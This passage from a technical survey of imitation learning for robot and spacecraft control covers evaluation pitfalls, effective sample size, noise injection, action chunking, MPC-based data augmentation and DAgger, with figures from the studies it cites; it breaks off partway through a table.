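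Diffusion Policy had the lowest held-out error in the study but succeeded in only 3 of 110 runs. In 96% of its runs the arm never left its rest position, probably because the operator had waited a moment before moving in each demonstration. According to Cowling's companion study, *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026), the median wait was 2.8 seconds, and these waits made up 17.4% of all frames. The correct action in those frames is to hold still, so a network that never moves scores well on them, both in training and in the held-out demonstrations. When Cowling cut the waits from the training data, success rose from 2 of 40 runs to 34 of 70, though held-out error looked slightly worse.

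The waiting frames can't be the whole explanation, since ACT trained on them too and always started. The room was also darker during the tests than during the recordings. In brighter light, Diffusion Policy started in 16 of 50 runs, compared with 2 of 50 for the same networks in dim light. Diffusion Policy's held-out error is low partly because Cowling scored it over the next 24 actions and ACT over the next 100, which are harder to predict. A fairer comparison is between SmolVLA and π0.5, which were both pretrained on other robot data and scored over 50 actions. After 200 demonstrations, SmolVLA had a held-out error of 4.98 and succeeded in 38% of runs, while π0.5 had an error of 5.11 and succeeded in 73%. Nearly all of the difference in success came from runs in which SmolVLA never started.

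A rising held-out loss, the classic symptom of memorising, can be misleading. Diffusion Policy's held-out loss rose to between 3.5 and 5.1 times its early value during training, while its action error stayed level or fell by up to 29%. The loss measures how well the network removes added noise from a recording, across all noise levels, not how good the final action is. Stopping training at the lowest loss would have left the action error up to 41% higher.

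### What 100 states from one trajectory are worth

Cowling's smallest budget has 12 demonstrations, which contain 6,139 frames but only 12 positions of the green ball. Another hundred frames from one of these demonstrations would teach the network nothing about a ball in a different position.

The *effective sample size* puts a number on this. It is the number of independent values whose average would be as precise as the average of the correlated ones. Take n values, each with variance σ², and let every pair have correlation ρ. The variance of their average is

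(1/n²) · [nσ² + n(n−1)ρσ²] = (σ²/n) · (1 + (n−1)ρ).

The average of m independent values has variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives

effective sample size = n / (1 + (n−1)ρ).

For n = 100 and ρ = 0.5, the effective sample size is 100/50.5, or about 2. Recording 1,000 states from the same trajectory barely changes it, because it cannot exceed 1/ρ. Adding a second, independent trajectory doubles it. If ρ were 0.5 within each of the kite's 200 training flights, their 80,000 states would estimate an average about as precisely as 400 independent states.

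Equal correlation describes fairly well something that stays fixed for a whole trajectory, such as the ball's position or the lighting, but the correlation in angles and speeds fades with time. If it falls by 10% with each step, 100 states are equivalent to about 6 independent ones and 1,000 to about 53, so a longer recording keeps adding information. *Learning from many trajectories* (Tu, Frostig and Soltanolkotabi, 2022) describes the usual rule, which is to divide the number of states by the *mixing time*, roughly the number of steps until the system's state barely depends on where it started.

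An effective sample size for an average is the right tool for judging a held-out error, but it can understate how useful the data are for learning a rule. Tu and colleagues studied linear regression on trajectories whose labels contain fresh noise at every step. Once there are at least about as many trajectories as input variables, the worst-case error shrinks with the total number of states just as it would if they were independent. Neighbouring states still help because each label has its own noise, which averages out. With too few trajectories, correlation increases the worst-case error. For 100 input variables and 10 trajectories, it is about ten times as large as with independent states, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. These results apply to prediction on new trajectories from the same source, not to a learner that drifts away from them.

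### One outcome for a whole game

AlphaGo, the program that beat the European Go champion, had an extreme form of this overfitting problem. Its value network predicts the winner from a board position, while a separate policy network proposes moves. In *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) first trained the value network on complete human games. Its mean squared error was 0.19 on the training set and 0.37 on the test set. Successive positions differ by one stone but share the same final result, so the network could learn to match a position to its game and output that game's result.

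Silver and colleagues then had the program play itself and took 30 million positions, each from a different game. The training error was now 0.226 and the test error 0.234. The two test errors aren't strictly comparable because the data changed from human games to self-play, but the gap between training and test error shrank from 0.18 to 0.008.

Controllers usually face a milder version of this problem, because the expert's action changes along a trajectory, so there is no single label to memorise. The problem gets worse if something outside the recorded state affects the expert's actions for a whole run. For example, if an MPC picks arbitrarily between two equally good routes in each run, a large enough network can memorise which route each run took, but this doesn't help it in a new run.

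### Splitting by state or by trajectory

If an engineer shuffles all the recorded states and holds out a random 10% for testing, a held-out state away from the ends of a trajectory has a 99% chance (1 − 0.1²) of having at least one of its two immediate neighbours in the training set. At Cowling's 30 frames per second, that neighbour is a thirtieth of a second away. A learner that only looked up the nearest recorded state would do well on this test, even if it did badly on a new trajectory. If AlphaGo's test positions had come from the training games in this way, the test error would probably have been close to the training error of 0.19, which would have hidden the memorising.

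The remedy is to hold out whole trajectories. *EgoGuide* (Xu, Nie and colleagues, 2026), a study of demonstrations recorded with a handheld gripper, splits its data this way to keep adjacent frames from appearing in both the training and held-out sets.

New trajectories may contain few new states. *UR-VC* (2026) examined 150 recordings of garment folding and found that, by one measure of image similarity, 98% of frames had a close match in another recording, or 69.9% under a stricter threshold. This repetition is not a flaw if the robot will meet the same states in use, but it means that a good score on held-out recordings is mostly evidence of how the controller performs in familiar situations.

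### Two flight datasets

Trajectories can also be near-copies of each other. Sánchez-Sánchez and Izzo (2016), in *Real-time optimal control via Deep Neural Networks*, trained networks to land a simulated quadcopter and three simulated spacecraft. Their expert was a solver that computes optimal trajectories but needs a good initial guess, so they generated starting states by random walk. After solving from one state, they shifted each variable by up to 2% of its range and used the old solution as the guess for the new state. Each walk ended after 300 trajectories, or sooner if it left the permitted region.

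For each landing problem, Sánchez-Sánchez and Izzo computed 135,000 trajectories and took 100 state-action pairs from each, giving 13.5 million pairs. The trajectories may have come from as few as 450 independent walks. Splitting them at random would have put neighbouring trajectories from the same walk in both the training and validation sets, so they generated 15,000 validation trajectories from separate walks. They were less strict about when to stop training, using 5% of the training data to decide. This probably did little harm, since the networks they flew had only about 3,400 weights and could hardly have memorised millions of pairs.

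From new starts inside the training region, between 95% and 100% of simulated landings succeeded, depending on the problem. They then tried starts outside it, 1,000 per region:

| Successful landings | Quadcopter | Simple spacecraft | Spacecraft with reaction wheel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the training region | 100% | 100% | 98.3% |
| Just outside | 84.4% | 88.8% | 57.9% |
| Farther outside | 75.0% | 57.8% | 34.9% |

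The validation set could not have predicted this drop, however carefully it was separated from the training set, because its walks covered the same region as the training walks. Sánchez-Sánchez and Izzo read the results as evidence that the networks had learned the underlying optimal rule and would not fail catastrophically far from normal conditions. The claim about catastrophic failure is hard to accept, because the simple spacecraft missed its target by 521 metres on average from the outermost region.

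Tailor and Izzo (2019), in *Learning the Optimal State-Feedback via Supervised Imitation Learning*, returned to the quadcopter with a solver that rarely needed a good initial guess. This let them draw 200,000 starting states uniformly and independently from a box in the five-dimensional state space. Each solution gave 59 states, for a total of 11.8 million. But every trajectory ends at the same target, so 200,000 of those states are identical and many more are close to the target.

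They found that the networks fit the expert accurately despite this skew. Even the largest network, with nine million weights, had a validation loss less than 2% above its training loss. They describe a split by trajectory only for the final test set, so the gap may be a little larger on unseen trajectories. In simulated flight, networks with two or more hidden layers typically came within 1% of the optimal cost.

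Small gains in accuracy did not improve flight performance. For the version of the task that penalises control effort, a network with seven hidden layers had a lower error than one with three (0.0066 versus 0.0070) but a higher excess cost (0.299% versus 0.199%). Tailor and Izzo trained each design only once, so chance may account for some of these differences.

The skew did have a visible effect once the quadcopter had arrived. The 200,000 copies of the target state don't all have the same action, because the solver continues whatever the trajectory was doing just before. Hovering requires one particular thrust and no rotation. The network learns roughly the average of the recorded actions, and the quadcopter settles where the network's output balances gravity. When Tailor and Izzo changed the region from which they drew starting states, the average action at the target moved closer to the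 hovering action, and the quadcopter settled closer to its target. The remaining offset ranged from 2 to 12 millimetres in the effort-minimising task and from 1.4 to 10.6 centimetres in the time-minimising one, and was largest for the least accurate networks.

They did not train on an evenly spread version of the same data, so they did not measure how much harm the skew did. With 200,000 scattered starts, even the sparse regions held many examples, but a few hundred trajectories with the same skew could leave almost no examples of the outer states. Thinning the densely sampled regions, as Castillo and colleagues did with their insulin data, would help, although a filter that keeps pairs with unusual actions would also keep some of the conflicting actions at the target.

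### Many short demonstrations or a few long ones

For a fixed number of recorded states, the 1/ρ limit implies that many short trajectories are better than a few long ones. The analysis by Tu and colleagues supports this only until there are enough trajectories for the number of inputs. After that, shortening them further brings no gain and can do harm. In their linear systems, every trajectory starts from the same state. If the training trajectories are a tenth as long as the test trajectories, the worst-case error is ten times as large for the same total number of states, because the short trajectories never reach the later states.

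A short demonstration doesn't have to start at the beginning, though. Xu and colleagues let people start recording in the middle of a task, while a headset showed how much the current view and hand position differed from earlier data. They argue that full demonstrations often end up in similar late states, so that recording more of them adds little there. With about 400 demonstrations of each kind, the guided data gave these results over 20 runs of a real robot:

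| Task | Frames, ordinary / guided | Success, ordinary / guided |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting peppers | 50,410 / 45,189 | 50% / 75% |
| Putting garlic in a drawer | 82,597 / 60,712 | 0% / 50% |
| Putting a cube in a box | 25,434 / 35,473 | 70% / 100% |

On two of the three tasks, the controller trained on fewer frames performed better. The guidance also changed where full demonstrations started, so the short recordings account for only part of the improvement, and we can't tell from these figures how much.

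*Bootstrapping Imitation Learning for Long-horizon Manipulation via Hierarchical Data Collection Space* (2025) goes further and records only the segments that contain important actions or in which errors tend to build up. With the same number of recordings and fewer frames in each, a real robot arm completed more tasks in a row. Choosing these segments requires someone to know in advance where the learner will go wrong. Recording more demonstrations is not a reliable alternative, because in the simulated tasks of *RoboManipBaselines* (2025), success often did not rise steadily with the number of demonstrations and sometimes fell.

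How much a trajectory can be shortened depends on what the learner would have learned from the missing part. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) analyses this trade-off for software agents that work through a command line. Its error bound has one term for what the learner misses when a teacher's trajectory stops early, and another that grows with length, because longer histories give the learner more to fit from the same number of examples. Under some conditions, the bound is lowest at an intermediate length. A pendulum controller that takes only the current state as input has no growing history to fit, so the main argument for shortening its trajectories is that this allows a wider choice of starting states.

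## Experiments that spread data around the expert's path

Varied starting states help only briefly, because a good expert soon brings every run back to the same path. In the earlier two-coordinate example, the expert does this by halving y at every step. An engineer can instead add states close to the path along its whole length. The engineer then needs a way to reach or construct those states and a source of correct actions for them.

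### Noise while the expert is in control

*Noise injection* disturbs the expert during the demonstration. The system receives the expert's action plus a small random push, but the computer records the state with only the action the expert chose. At the next step the expert corrects the effect of the push, so the recording contains many small recoveries. The expert labels these states just by continuing the demonstration. The drawbacks are a rougher demonstration and, on a real machine, some risk of damage.

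The method goes back to *DART* (2017), by Laskey, Lee and colleagues. DART shapes the noise to match the current learner's errors, so it alternates between collecting demonstrations and retraining. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* proves that noise of one fixed size, equal in all directions, is enough, so the engineer can collect all the data before training begins.

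In the two-coordinate example, with noise on v, the next y under the expert is 0.5y plus a push. If the pushes have a standard deviation of 0.1, the standard deviation of y settles at 0.1/√(1 − 0.5²), or about 0.115, for the rest of the run. The recorded action is exactly −0.6y, so the learner can recover the missing gain from these states. Noise also lets a learner tell systems A and B apart, because their experts act alike only when y is 0.

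Noise injection also puts the data where the learner will need them. The learner's errors and the injected noise both enter the system through the actions, so the system magnifies them in the same directions. The demonstrations therefore spread out most where the learner would drift fastest. Directions that the actions can't influence get almost no data, but the learner's errors barely reach them either. This is why the theorem assumes less than the well-spread condition, which requires variation in every direction. However, the analysis assumes a system without external disturbances, so it doesn't cover a gust of wind that pushes the state in a direction the actions can't.

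The theorem assumes that the expert stabilises the system and that the dynamics, the expert and the learner are all smooth. The system may be unstable without control. Half of the demonstrations have noise of size σ and half have none. Let E be the learner's squared imitation error on this mixture, summed over a run of T steps. The squared distance between the learner's run and the expert's, also summed over the run and capped at 1 per step, is then at most

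c · T · E/σ².

The constant c depends on the system and the controllers, and σ must stay below a limit set by the curvature of the dynamics and of the expert's rule. The exponential lower bound for unstable systems doesn't apply here, because its proof covers only undisturbed demonstrations.

An MPC doesn't quite meet the smoothness condition, because its action changes slope abruptly wherever a limit becomes active. The researchers expect the result to extend to rules made of smooth pieces but have not proved it.

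### Why noisy runs alone are not enough

If every demonstration is noisy, an error remains however well the learner fits the data. The proof uses the system x' = x + u with the expert u = −x, where x and u each have d coordinates. Without noise, the expert reaches zero in one step and stays there. With noise, the expert still cancels its current state exactly, but the noise then adds a new push, so every recorded state after the first step equals the latest push.

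In many dimensions, random pushes of typical size σ almost never land near zero, so the recordings form a hollow shell around it. A learner can match the expert perfectly on the shell and still be wrong at the centre. If C limits how sharply the learner's rule may curve, its error at zero can be as large as a constant times Cσ², which gives a squared error of order C²σ⁴. Additional noisy demonstrations would be very unlikely to reduce this error. When run without noise, the learner goes straight to zero, takes the wrong action there and moves away. A single noise-free demonstration visits zero and records the correct action.

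How much this matters depends on the number of actions and the type of noise. If the pushes are spread evenly through a d-dimensional ball of radius σ, with one dimension per motor, 1/2^d of them land within half that radius. That is half of them for one motor, 1.6% for six and about one in a million for 20. If every push has exactly size σ, as in the robot tests below, none land there.

The mixture also changes how much noise to use. With noisy runs alone, the paper's upper bound contains the sum E/σ² + kσ², where k is a constant. More noise reduces the first term and increases the second. For E = 10⁻⁶ and k = 1, the best σ is about 0.03 and the sum is 0.002. Mixing in clean runs removes the second term, so the engineer can choose σ = 0.5, if the smoothness limit allows it, and E/σ² is then 0.000004. The two bounds have different constants, but only the mixture's bound allows large noise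 to remain useful as the imitation error shrinks.

The researchers tested these predictions on HalfCheetah and on Humanoid, a simulated two-legged robot that falls over easily. Each run lasted 300 steps. They trained five networks for each setting and tested each network in 100 runs. On HalfCheetah, noise injection with one batch of data performed about as well as DAgger and DART, which divided the same number of demonstrations into five rounds. More noise worked better, up to the highest level tested, which moved each of the six joint commands by about 0.4 on a scale from −1 to 1.

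On Humanoid, both iterative methods sometimes did worse than plain noise injection. The researchers had to use less noise there because the expert itself fell. They set the upper limit on noise at 0.25, where falls had cut the total length of the demonstrations to 80% of the maximum.

Another experiment varied the share of clean demonstrations on HalfCheetah. Mixing clean and noisy runs helped, but the exact share made little difference once there were enough noisy runs. A refined version of the bound predicts this, because neither the noise level nor the length of the run affects it much when the imitation error is small enough.

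### When more variety hurts

The recorder has to store the action the expert intended. If it stores the action the system received, the demonstrations visit the same states but their labels contain the noise. *Data Quality in Imitation Learning* (Belkhale, Cui and Sadigh, 2023) compared noise that disturbed the system but left the labels clean with noise in the expert's own actions, which made the labels noisy too. The experiments used scripted experts in two simulated tasks, moving a point around an obstacle and placing a square nut on a peg with a robot arm.

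With plenty of data (1,000 demonstrations for the point and 200 for the arm), noisy actions were only moderately worse than disturbances that produced the same spread of states. A little noise in the actions even helped. With 10 and 50 demonstrations, noisy actions were much worse, because noise in the labels averages out to zero only over many examples.

More noise doesn't compensate for this. In the two-coordinate example, pushes with standard deviation s give y a standard deviation of 1.155s, which helps the regression, but labels that include the pushes have an error of s, which hurts it. The standard error of the estimated gain after N steps is

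s / (1.155s · √N) = 0.87/√N,

so the noise level cancels.

Even with clean labels, the nut task went worse once the disturbances exceeded a certain level. Belkhale and colleagues attribute this to data that have become too sparse, and give a formula for the effect. Suppose the next state has d coordinates, each with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, and N demonstrations pass through the current state. The chance that the learner's next state is within ε of a recorded one in every coordinate is

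1 − (1 − erf(ε/2σ)^d)^N,

where erf is the error function from statistics. For four coordinates and σ = ε, the chance is 53% with 10 demonstrations and 98% with 50. Doubling the noise reduces these figures to 6% and 25%. The formula assumes that a network knows nothing beyond a distance ε from its data, which is too pessimistic for a smooth rule.

Belkhale and colleagues also measured recordings of human operators for the nut task. Three of the sets contain 100 demonstrations each, by operators of different skill:

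| Operators | Success of the learner | Steps per demonstration | Variance of actions in similar states | Similarity of states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better | 36% | 190 | 0.062 | 0.00018 |
| Okay | 12% | 250 | 0.099 | 0.00017 |
| Worse | 2% | 350 | 0.061 | 0.00012 |

The worst operators produced the most varied states, so variety alone didn't make good data. But their actions also had the lowest measured variance, which doesn't fit the argument that consistent actions make good data. Belkhale and colleagues suspect that the variance measure misses differences that develop over several steps, such as grasping the nut in different places. The demonstrations also differ in length and skill, so the controlled noise experiments are the stronger evidence.

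Later work supports the finding about noisy labels. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection* compared clean and noisy labels on HalfCheetah at two noise levels, with no undisturbed runs in either set. Training on noisy labels was catastrophic at the higher level, while clean labels improved performance. The test used random noise, so it doesn't show how much harm the less regular inconsistencies of human operators do.

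### Committing to several actions at a time

*Action chunking* changes how the learner acts and needs no new states. The network predicts a sequence of actions, called a *chunk*, from one state, and the controller carries out several of them before it measures the state again. This can help when the system is stable without control, because the learner has fewer chances to react wrongly to its own errors, although control engineers usually advise against acting without feedback.

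Systems A and B again make this concrete. In the demonstrations x falls to 0.6x at each step, so a learner can keep u at 0 and predict the chunk −0.3x, −0.18x, −0.108x and so on for v. Suppose it ignores y. If it looks at the state at every step, y grows by 20% a step in system A. If it commits to ℓ actions, its plan depends only on the value of x at the start, and the system's own damping acts on y in the meantime. Each chunk multiplies y by

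0.9^(ℓ−1) · (0.9 + 0.3ℓ).

| Actions per chunk | 1 | 8 | 16 | 20 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in y over one chunk | × 1.20 | × 1.58 | × 1.17 | × 0.93 | × 0.47 |

Chunks of 8 slow the growth of y to about 6% a step, and chunks of 19 or more make y shrink. In system B, y shrinks with chunks of any length. The same learner now works in both systems, although no single response to y could stabilise both when the learner acted one step at a time.

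The general theorem assumes that the system is stable on its own and that the chunks come from a controller that would stabilise some model of the system, even an inaccurate one. The chunks must also be long enough, but the required length grows only with the logarithm of the constants that describe the system and the controller. Under these conditions, the squared distance from the expert's run is at most a constant times the squared imitation error, and the constant doesn't depend on the length of the run. Ordinary networks aren't guaranteed to meet the assumption about the controller, but chunking still helped them in the experiments.

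One experiment used a simulated arm that has to hang up a tool. Learners trained on 100 demonstrations succeeded far more often with chunking, which means carrying out several predicted actions before taking a new observation. Predicting a long sequence and using only its first action helped much less. Very long chunks did worse, since 32 actions at 20 per second leave the arm without feedback for 1.6 seconds. The expert was a deterministic network that saw the full state, so two common explanations for chunking's success, hidden information and experts that choose at random, cannot account for these results.

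The arm is stable because the network commands positions and a fast low-level controller tracks them. HalfCheetah has no such controller, and chunking ruined its performance. An upright pendulum driven directly by a motor is also unstable, so it would need noise injection or another source of states near the expert's path.

Long action chunks reduce some of the benefit of noise injection. In a noisy demonstration, the later actions in a chunk respond to pushes that have not happened yet when the chunk begins. The network has to predict those actions from the first state alone, and even clean labels look random given only that state. Noise injection still helped the tool-hanging arm when half the demonstrations had noise.

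### Labels from the derivative of the MPC solution

An MPC expert can label nearby states without visiting them or solving a new problem for each. Krishnamoorthy (2020), in *A Sensitivity-based Data Augmentation Framework for Model Predictive Control Policy Approximation*, uses the derivative of the solution. An optimal plan s for state x satisfies a set of equations, written φ(s, x) = 0. If x changes slightly, s has to change so that the equations still hold:

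(∂φ/∂s) · (ds/dx) + ∂φ/∂x = 0.

This is a linear system for ds/dx, which describes how the whole plan changes with the state. The first action is part of the plan, so the label for a neighbouring state x + Δx is

u + (du/dx) · Δx.

The solver has already computed most of what is needed to find the derivative, and the same derivative can be used for any number of neighbours. In the two-coordinate example, the derivative would give the gain of −0.6 even at a state on the line y = 0.

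The label's error grows with the square of the distance Δx. The formula also fails if a different set of limits becomes active between the original state and its neighbour, because the expert's rule has a corner where the set changes. Krishnamoorthy discards neighbours that lie past such a change.

Krishnamoorthy tried the method on the simulated reactor that Hertneck and colleagues had used. Solving 64 problems on a coarse grid took 36 seconds, and the derivatives of those solutions gave 23,516 more labels in 176 seconds. Producing 24,503 labels by solving the full problem on the finer grid took 3.6 hours. A network trained on the 64 solutions alone strayed far from the MPC's trajectories. One trained with the labels from derivatives followed them almost exactly, as did one trained on the full solutions. The result was similar for a building's heating, where the network has eight inputs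 and 330 full solutions supplied 6,600 further labels.

The reactor's low-compute set has 987 fewer points than the full one, about 4% of the total. The missing points are the discarded neighbours, which lie across a corner from the nearest solved state. Castillo and colleagues found that labels matter most where the expert's action changes quickly, so such gaps could do more harm with a different expert.

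Krishnamoorthy later removed most of the error in *An Improved Data Augmentation Scheme for Model Predictive Control Policy Approximation*. The derivative now supplies only a first guess, and a few correction steps then bring the plan to a chosen accuracy. For a pendulum, the two methods produced about 10,000 labels each from ever fewer full solutions:

| Full solutions | Largest error, derivative only | Largest error, corrected | Time, corrected | Time, solving everything |
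|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.34 | 0.0074 | 12.0 s | 466 s |
| 9 | 12.51 | 0.028 | 8.7 s | 456 s |
| 1 | 79.88 | 0.018 | 13.0 s | 543 s |

In closed loop, networks trained on uncorrected labels performed worse as each solution was used to label a larger neighbourhood. With corrected labels, even the network whose data came from a single full solution controlled the pendulum satisfactorily. For a quadcopter with 12 state variables, generating 10,020 labels from 20 full solutions took 100 seconds instead of 850 seconds. This time saving was much smaller than for the pendulum, and the quadcopter comparison covered only the labels and included no test flights.

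In both papers, the solved states come from grids or random samples of a whole region. The same calculation works for states near the expert's path, but the experiments don't show how far from the path a learner needs data.

### States from a tube around the plan

*Tube-guided augmentation*, a method by Andrea Tagliabue and Jonathan How, sets the width of that band from the expert's design. The expert is a robust MPC that plans a path as if there were no disturbances and adds a simple linear correction whenever the state leaves that path. If the disturbances never exceed a known size, the state stays inside a region around the path called the *tube*. The engineer draws extra training states from the tube and labels each with the planned action plus the linear correction, which requires no new optimisation.

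In the two-coordinate example, the expert keeps the magnitude of y within twice the largest push. If disturbances push y by at most 0.1 per step, the tube is the interval from −0.2 to 0.2, and every state in it has the label −0.6y. Random pushes of the same size would rarely bring y close to 0.2, because that takes a long series of large pushes in one direction. Sampling from the tube covers its edges as well as its centre.

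The engineer has to know a bound on the disturbances beforehand and use it to design a robust MPC, which has tighter limits than an ordinary one. If the bound is too small, the system can leave the tube and reach states where the learner again has no data. If it is too large, the MPC becomes conservative and the network has to fit states that never occur. Unlike noise injection, sampling from the tube can cover states that disturbances reach but actions don't.

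### Optimal trajectories computed backwards

Engineers can generate optimal spacecraft trajectories with very little computation by working backward from the destination. Optimal control theory pairs each state variable with a *costate*, which measures how much a small change in that variable would change the objective over the rest of the trajectory. Together, the state and costates determine the best action and how they both change over time. To find an optimal trajectory from a given start, a solver has to guess the initial costates repeatedly until the trajectory ends at the target, which is slow and often fails.

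*Backward generation of optimal examples* solves this problem once. The engineer then returns to the end of the solution, changes the final costates slightly and integrates the equations backwards in time. The result is a new trajectory that still ends at the target and satisfies the same optimality conditions. A cart that has to stop at a target with the least effort is simple enough to calculate by hand. If a and b are its final costates, then τ seconds before arrival it has

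acceleration −(b + aτ), speed bτ + aτ²/2, and position −(bτ²/2 + aτ³/6).

Every choice of a and b gives another optimal approach, with the correct action at every moment. But the engineer can't choose the starting states directly, because the equations determine them.

Holt, Origer and Izzo (2025), in *Comparing Behavioural Cloning and Reinforcement Learning for Spacecraft Guidance and Control Networks*, used this method for two simulated flights between planetary orbits and two simulated landings, on the asteroid Psyche and comet 67P. For each mission, they generated between 240,000 and 400,000 trajectories and took 100 states from each. They varied the size of the costate changes to spread the data around the original path. Generating the trajectories took seconds, and cloning took one to three hours. For comparison, they trained networks of the same size by *reinforcement learning*, in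 which the network learns from rewards for its own attempts. This training took one to 24 hours.

When flights began from the planned start and met no disturbances, the cloned network usually stayed closer to the optimum than the other network. On the first orbital flight, which lasts four and a half years, the cloned network took 5 days longer than the optimum and the other took 15 days longer. On the landing on Psyche, the cloned network arrived with 0.22% less mass than the optimal solution and the other with 1.48% less. But on the flight to Mars, the cloned network arrived at 1,502 metres per second relative to the planet, above the limit of 1,000.

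Holt and colleagues then ran 200 simulations for each type of disturbance. The table shows how often the spacecraft reached the target with an acceptable position and speed, first for cloning and then for reinforcement learning.

| Mission | Altered start | Engine outages | Navigation errors | Thrust errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First orbital flight | 100% / 100% | 98.5% / 93% | 98% / 100% | 84.5% / 98.5% |
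| Earth to Mars | 4% / 100% | 2.5% / 93.5% | 7.5% / 100% | 0.5% / 87% |
| Psyche | 22% / 100% | 64.5% / 92.5% | 82% / 100% | 0% / 100% |
| Comet 67P | 100% / 100% | 19% / 96% | 0% / 74.5% | 100% / 100% |

The cloned networks failed for different reasons. On the Mars flight, the network missed the speed limit even without disturbances. All its training trajectories end where Mars will be at one fixed time, so the network has no information about where the planet is at any other time. On the comet landing, navigation errors pushed the spacecraft well outside the bundle of training trajectories. A bundle that converges on one target is also narrowest just before arrival, when the spacecraft has the least time to recover.

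The reinforcement learning networks trained with random starting states and random variations in their actions, while the cloned networks trained only on undisturbed optimal paths. The results therefore don't show that reinforcement learning is inherently more robust. A fairer comparison would add similar disturbances to the cloning data and label the resulting states with optimal actions. Holt and colleagues suggest adding more trajectories.

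The comet landing also shows that a controller cloned from data around one path won't find a fundamentally different route, however much data there is. The solver's route circled the comet one and a half times, as seen from the comet's rotating surface, and every cloned trajectory was a variation on it. Reinforcement learning found a route with only half a turn, which took 11.6 hours instead of 15.7 and used slightly less fuel.

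## Experiments that collect the states the learner reaches

Noise injection and tube sampling rely on a guess about how far the learner will stray from the expert's path. *DAgger*, short for dataset aggregation, instead runs the learner to find out.

### The DAgger loop

The algorithm of Ross and colleagues needs only an ordinary regression or classification method and an expert that can answer queries:

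1. Record the expert in control and train a first learner on the data.
2. Let the learner control the system and record the states it visits.
3. Ask the expert for its action in each of those states.
4. Add the new pairs to all the earlier ones and train a new learner on the whole set.
5. Repeat from step 2, and at the end keep the learner that does best in validation.

If the first learner lets the pendulum's rod arrive too low, the next round's data include that state and the expert's correction. Each new learner reaches different states, so the loop has to repeat.

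### Why the extra cost can grow linearly

The T²ε bound assumes the worst after the first mistake because ε covers only the expert's states. Suppose ε instead measures the learner's mistake rate in the states the learner itself visits. Let u be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Then

J(π) ≤ J(κ) + uTε.

The proof uses a sequence of controllers in which controller t lets the learner act for the first t steps and the expert for the rest, so controller 0 is the expert and controller T is the learner. Controllers t − 1 and t differ only in who acts at step t, in a state that the learner reached on its own. Replacing the expert with the learner at that step raises the expected cost only if the learner makes a mistake there, and then by at most u. The mistake probabilities over all T steps add up to Tε, so the learner's expected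 cost exceeds the expert's by at most uTε.

For 100 steps and a mistake rate of 0.001, the bound on the extra cost falls from 10 to 0.5 if the expert can recover from any mistake at a cost of at most 5 (u = 5). If one mistake can add a cost of 1 at every remaining step, u is 100 and the bound stays at 10.

This holds for any learner with a low error in its own states. Ross and colleagues' proof that DAgger finds such a learner needs two more assumptions. The first is that training has *no regret*. In each round, the current learner's loss is measured on the new states it reaches, before it trains on them. The average of these losses over the rounds must approach that of the best single controller chosen with hindsight. Retraining on all the data so far achieves this if the loss is strongly convex, as in regularised linear regression. The second assumption is that the best single controller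 has a low loss on all the collected states. Some learner in the sequence then has a similarly low loss in its own states, though it need not be the last one.

A neural network's loss isn't convex, and a small network may not fit the expert in every state that the early, inaccurate learners visited. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, also warns that the improved bounds don't guarantee performance from finite data. Ross and colleagues prove a finite-data version, but it requires on the order of u²T² rounds, which is 250,000 in the example above, ignoring constants.

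The same chain of controllers works for continuous actions if it adds up the sizes of the errors. In the two-coordinate example, an error e in v shifts the next y by e, and the expert then halves the shift at every step. One error therefore adds at most e + e/2 + e/4 + … = 2e to the total distance of y from zero. Over a run of T steps, the learner's extra total distance is at most 2T times its average error in the states it reaches. The learner trained on the line y = 0 has a large error in those states, and DAgger would include them in its next training set.

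### Two video games and a cluttered table

Ross and colleagues needed far fewer rounds of DAgger than their theorem requires. In a kart-racing game, a human supplied the correct steering, and a linear controller learned to predict it from the screen image. Each round added one lap, or about 1,000 examples. A learner trained only on the human's laps didn't improve with more data, because the laps were nearly identical. With DAgger, the kart almost never fell off the track after 5 rounds and never after 15.

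In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that jumps well before each obstacle, so its recordings never show Mario standing right against one. The learner trained on these recordings often got stuck there. DAgger's early learners got stuck too, but the expert then supplied the action that frees Mario. After 20 rounds, Mario covered about 3,000 units in stages around 4,200 units long.

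The gain was smaller in reading handwritten words, where the learner's previous guess supplies only 26 of its 154 inputs. DAgger identified 85.5% of letters correctly, compared with 83.6% for a learner trained with the correct previous letter. A wrong guess changes the next input only a little, so the training data already resembled the inputs the learner received when using its own guesses.

Boyalakuntla, Pawar and colleagues (2026) repeat the comparison with a neural network and an equal number of labels in *Plan-Conditioned Imitation for Robust Object Retrieval under Self-Occlusion in Dense Clutter*. They trained a robot arm to push objects aside until it can grasp a target. The learner succeeded in 66.7% of simulated scenes when trained on 26,373 labels from pushes that the expert controlled, and in 87.8% when trained on the same number of labels with states from its own runs. The improvement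 can't come from extra data, which is a common doubt about methods that collect more in every round.

### Recomputing the optimal path partway

Random starting states don't prevent this drift. In *Initial Value Problem Enhanced Sampling for Closed-Loop Optimal Control Design*, Zhang, Long and colleagues (2022) trained a network to land a simulated quadcopter, described by 12 state variables, in 16 seconds. The training data were optimal paths from 500 starting states drawn uniformly from a box. In one typical flight, the trained network followed the optimal path for about 10 seconds and then left it. The quantity being minimized came to 3,296 for this flight, compared with 6.3 for the optimal path.

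Their remedy, which now goes by the name *progressive optimal path sampling*, collects new states at a few chosen times:

1. Train a network on the 500 optimal paths.
2. Fly it from the same 500 starts, stop at 10 seconds, and compute a new optimal path from each state it has reached.
3. Replace all training data after 10 seconds with the new paths and train a new network.
4. Fly the new network to 14 seconds and do the same again.

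Zhang and colleagues suggest querying the solver when the distance between the learner's states and the training data starts to grow quickly. Each solution labels the whole remaining path, so the method needs far fewer solutions than querying at every step. Paths that start later are also shorter and easier to compute. Solving a full path took 5.1 seconds, compared with 1.9 seconds for a path starting at the 10-second mark and 1.3 seconds for one starting at the 14-second mark.

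The table shows the learner's cost divided by the optimal cost on 200 new starts, averaged over five training runs. The first network, trained on 500 paths, had a mean ratio of 16.4 (Zhang and colleagues capped each ratio at 20). All the methods in the table used 1,500 solutions, except the one that chose starts with badly predicted costs, which needed more.

| Source of training paths | Mean ratio | Median ratio |
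|---|---|---|
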